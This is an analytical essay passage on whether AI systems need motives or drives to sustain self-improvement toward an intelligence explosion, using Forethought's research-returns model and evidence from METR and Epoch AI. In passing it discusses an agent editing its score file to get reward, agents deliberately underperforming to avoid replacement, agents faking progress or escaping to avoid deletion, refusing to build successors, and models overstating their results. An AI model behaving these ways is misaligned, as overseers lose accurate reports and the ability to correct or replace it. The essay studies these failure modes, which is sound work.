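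But the death of the sun would discourage only a machine that cared about permanence, not one trying to cut training costs by next spring. The loop is also less likely to break down when people are running it. If a company's new model were as listless as Boyden's game player, the company could retrain it or go back to the previous version, as it would with a model that wrote bad code. Boyden's warning is most relevant to machines that build their successors without supervision. Even those machines need only a goal that lasts from one generation to the next, and that goal need not come from hunger or fear.

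### Four ways to keep the loop going

Suppose a company wants to make its models cheaper to train. Its researchers could set each task themselves. They might ask an agent to test a new way of ordering the training data. After reading the result, they would decide what to ask next. People supply the motive at every step, so the work stops when they lose interest, run out of money or have to obey a ban. It also can't go faster than they can choose the next task.

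Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes work still fairly close to this. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The company could instead give a standing instruction to keep cutting training costs and to pass the job on to each better model. The motive still comes from the company, but nobody has to renew it. Software can give every new model the same instruction, but the models must still be trained to follow it. The loop stops if the company withdraws the instruction or a new model no longer follows it. It also fails if the agents follow the instruction literally but defeat its purpose, for instance by making models that are cheap to train because they are worse.

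An agent might also improve itself as a means to some other goal, as Jebari and Lundborg's Iron Ore AI does. That goal supplies the motive only while further improvement helps to achieve it. Suppose an agent wants to cure a disease and would need ten years at its present ability, but can double its speed with each six months it spends on self-improvement. One round cuts the total time, including self-improvement, to 5.5 years, two to 3.5, three to 2.75 and four to about 2.6. A fifth would raise it to about 2.8, so the agent stops after four and works on the cure. If its goal were to calculate the digits of pi for ever, it would have no such stopping point.

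An agent would also have to trust its successor to share its goal. Suppose the agent can do one unit of good for that goal, and a successor would do three units if it shared the goal but none if it didn't. Building the successor is then worthwhile only if the chance that it shares the goal is more than one in three. An agent that couldn't check whether a successor would share its goal might stop, even though it had the skill to build one.

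Finally, an agent might improve itself because it wants greater intelligence for its own sake. A designer, a training process or selection among competing systems would have to give it that desire, and each generation would have to pass it on. Withdrawing an instruction would not stop such an agent, but rivals, a lack of chips or a successor that wanted something else might. Only this one of the four arrangements requires the machine to want improvement as an end. The desire could still be a disposition produced by training, without the machine having any stake in its own survival.

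### A model of research effort

The effect of a motive on an intelligence explosion depends on how research effort turns into better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI systems can do all the research needed to improve AI software and the amount of hardware stays fixed.

In its simplest example, one system writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems, which together write two papers a month. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three quarters as long as the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three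 take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.

Forethought sums up these cases in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. For each doubling of software, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Meanwhile the workforce doubles, so

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. The table shows some examples in which the first doubling takes a month.

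| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Days for the next four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 25, 20, 17, 14 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that r was about 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate for computer chess was 0.8. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls the data weak and concludes that targeted experiments are the best way forward.

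In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Forethought's model already allows for some diminishing returns, since each doubling takes more papers than the last even when r is 1.4. Thorstad also points out that rapid growth often levels off. In a well-known 1960 model, the world's population became infinite in 2026. The eight months in Forethought's example deserve similar caution, and Forethought itself expects physical limits to end any explosion eventually.

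Neither the formula nor the table includes motive. To add it, let m be the share of the systems' working time that goes into useful research on AI. If m is a half instead of 1, every doubling takes twice as long, and the eight months become sixteen. Each doubling is still shorter than the last by the same proportion, so weak but steady motivation delays an explosion without preventing it.

A loss of enthusiasm from one generation to the next can prevent it. If m is multiplied by q at each doubling of software, then

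length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1) ÷ q

In the example where each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, progress stops accelerating if q, the share of the previous generation's commitment that each generation keeps, falls to 0.75. Boyden's worry therefore rules out an explosion only if each generation loses at least a quarter of that commitment. If r is 1.4, a loss of 18 per cent is enough.

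The model treats a machine with needs and an obedient one the same if both spend the same share of their time on useful research. A motive matters only if it changes how much a machine works or what it works on, since work on useless questions adds nothing. If needs made machines better at choosing questions, the machines would write more useful papers in the same time, but that would be a gain in skill. No motive can remove the two bottlenecks that Forethought discusses: training a new AI model can take months, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once.

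Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that intellectual work grows in proportion to software quality. This amounts to setting q at 1, so that every generation works as hard as the last. The assumption is reasonable for machines that do what people ask, but it might not hold for machines with drives of their own.

### Whether drives would slow an explosion

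Suppose the systems in Forethought's example work only to cover a fixed monthly electricity bill and stop once they have paid it, as animals stop eating when they are full. When their software becomes twice as efficient, they can pay the bill in half the time, so q is 0.5. The shorter working time cancels out the doubling of the workforce, so each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, however large r is. A designer could prevent this by raising the bill after every improvement, but then the pressure to keep improving would come from the designer.

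A system might also satisfy its drive without doing the work the drive was meant to motivate. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current into their own brains. Boyden had the same problem in mind when he compared machines to people with addictions, whose motives respond to something that only imitates what they need. The agents in Metoyer's grid behaved similarly when they had a button that reset their needs, and almost none learned to open the door.

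A system that can rewrite software has more than one way to raise its reward. Suppose a research agent receives a reward equal to its successor's score on a test. Months of good research might raise the score from 70 to 75, while changing one line in the file that stores the result would raise it to 100. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward will change the file if it can, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a way. An intelligence explosion driven by such a reward could end when the agents became intelligent enough to change the file.

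This danger applies to any reward that an agent can reach, not just to artificial hunger. It is less serious for an agent whose goal concerns the world outside the reward. An agent whose goal is to build a successor that can prove more theorems can predict that editing the file will prove none. But training may not produce the goal that designers intended, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face focused heavily on how their test was scored. An animal-like drive seems especially vulnerable because it aims to change the system's own state.

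An agent with a survival stake would have a further reason not to design a better successor, since the successor might replace it. Di Paolo expects a machine that cares about itself to refuse some tasks, and designing its replacement would be an obvious one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even agents with no real stake were more likely to give wrong answers on purpose when doing well meant that another model would take over. An agent could avoid being replaced by upgrading itself piece by piece, as Good suggested, if it regarded the upgraded version as itself.

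A survival stake could also speed up the research. If a company permanently deleted any agent that made no progress, an agent that feared deletion would have a strong reason to make progress, but an equally strong reason to fake it, hide its mistakes or escape. An obedient agent with the same skills would do the research without these problems, so a company that wanted an intelligence explosion would have little reason to prefer the agent that feared deletion.

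### How much AI research AI systems already do

AI has begun to speed up its own development, with people still directing the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study by a METR team that spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the method, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

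Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Claude had no artificial hunger, yet its help seems to have sped up work on its successors, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the process can't start until machines have drives.

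Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but lists several things that still could, including a decision by the companies to stop or by others to stop them. Such decisions are what Chalmers calls motivational defeaters, and the motives involved are human. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) covers the same findings, and the calls mentioned in its headline show that some people already want this kind of intervention.

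Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training. This makes an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware more plausible. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of it could still hold back the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

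Agents can also work alone for longer. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results for public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. If the original rate continued, a time horizon of one day's work would grow to eight days' work in a year.

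The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because answers are easy to check. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Two other studies tested the kind of research that an explosion would need. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task,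 but they already knew about the human method. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

### Missing motivation or missing skill

An unmotivated researcher would leave much of the budget unspent, put off the tedious parts or give up early. The agents in these two studies mostly did the opposite. They ran expensive experiments and finished the engineering, which a bored person might skip. But they lacked a good idea, or couldn't tell that their idea was poor. A lack of needs also can't explain why Sol did so much better than Fable.

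Lack of practice explains models' poor research better than lack of motive does, and it may also explain why they judge research proposals poorly. If models did poor research because nothing mattered to them, we would expect them to be poor at programming too, since it matters to them no more than research does, but they program well.

The exaggerated write-ups fit the other explanation better, since a researcher who cared about the truth would want to know whether the method worked. But scientists with a lot at stake also exaggerate, sometimes because of those stakes. A model may overstate its results because people rated confident reports more highly during training. Rewarding accurate reports might correct this without giving the model anything to lose.

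Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by running the same model on a task like Epoch AI's in three ways, with equal budgets. In the first set of runs, the model would work alone. In the second, a program would tell it to look for a better method whenever it tried to finish. In the third, an expert would suggest a promising direction, but only at the start. If the repeated message closed most of the gap, the model had the skill and lacked only persistence, which a program can supply. If only the expert's suggestion helped, the model lacked judgement.

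### What a forecaster should change

The answer affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that AI systems will acquire the missing research skills within ten years. If they do, the forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that someone will keep them working on AI and, if that happens too, a 50 per cent chance that r will stay above 1 for long enough to produce an explosion. Multiplying these gives a 27 per cent chance of an explosion.

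If the models turned out to lack only persistence, they would already have the skills, so the forecaster should raise the estimate. The 60 per cent might become 95, which would bring the total to about 43 per cent. The explosion could also come sooner, because adding a standing instruction takes far less time than teaching a model to judge research.

The evidence so far suggests that the models lack skill that more practice can supply. If so, the estimate can stay near 27 per cent, and the forecaster should pay less attention to how long a model can work on checkable tasks and more to whether it gets better at choosing questions and recognising poor results. If those abilities improved as quickly as programming has, the 60 per cent figure would be too low.

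The forecaster should lower the estimate sharply only if practice failed to close the gap and machines with needs then did better than identical machines without them. Someone would then have to build machines with the right needs, and those machines might refuse to design their successors. If the forecaster gave a 20 per cent chance to someone building such machines and cut the chance of sustained work on AI from 90 to 70 per cent, the estimate would be 7 per cent.
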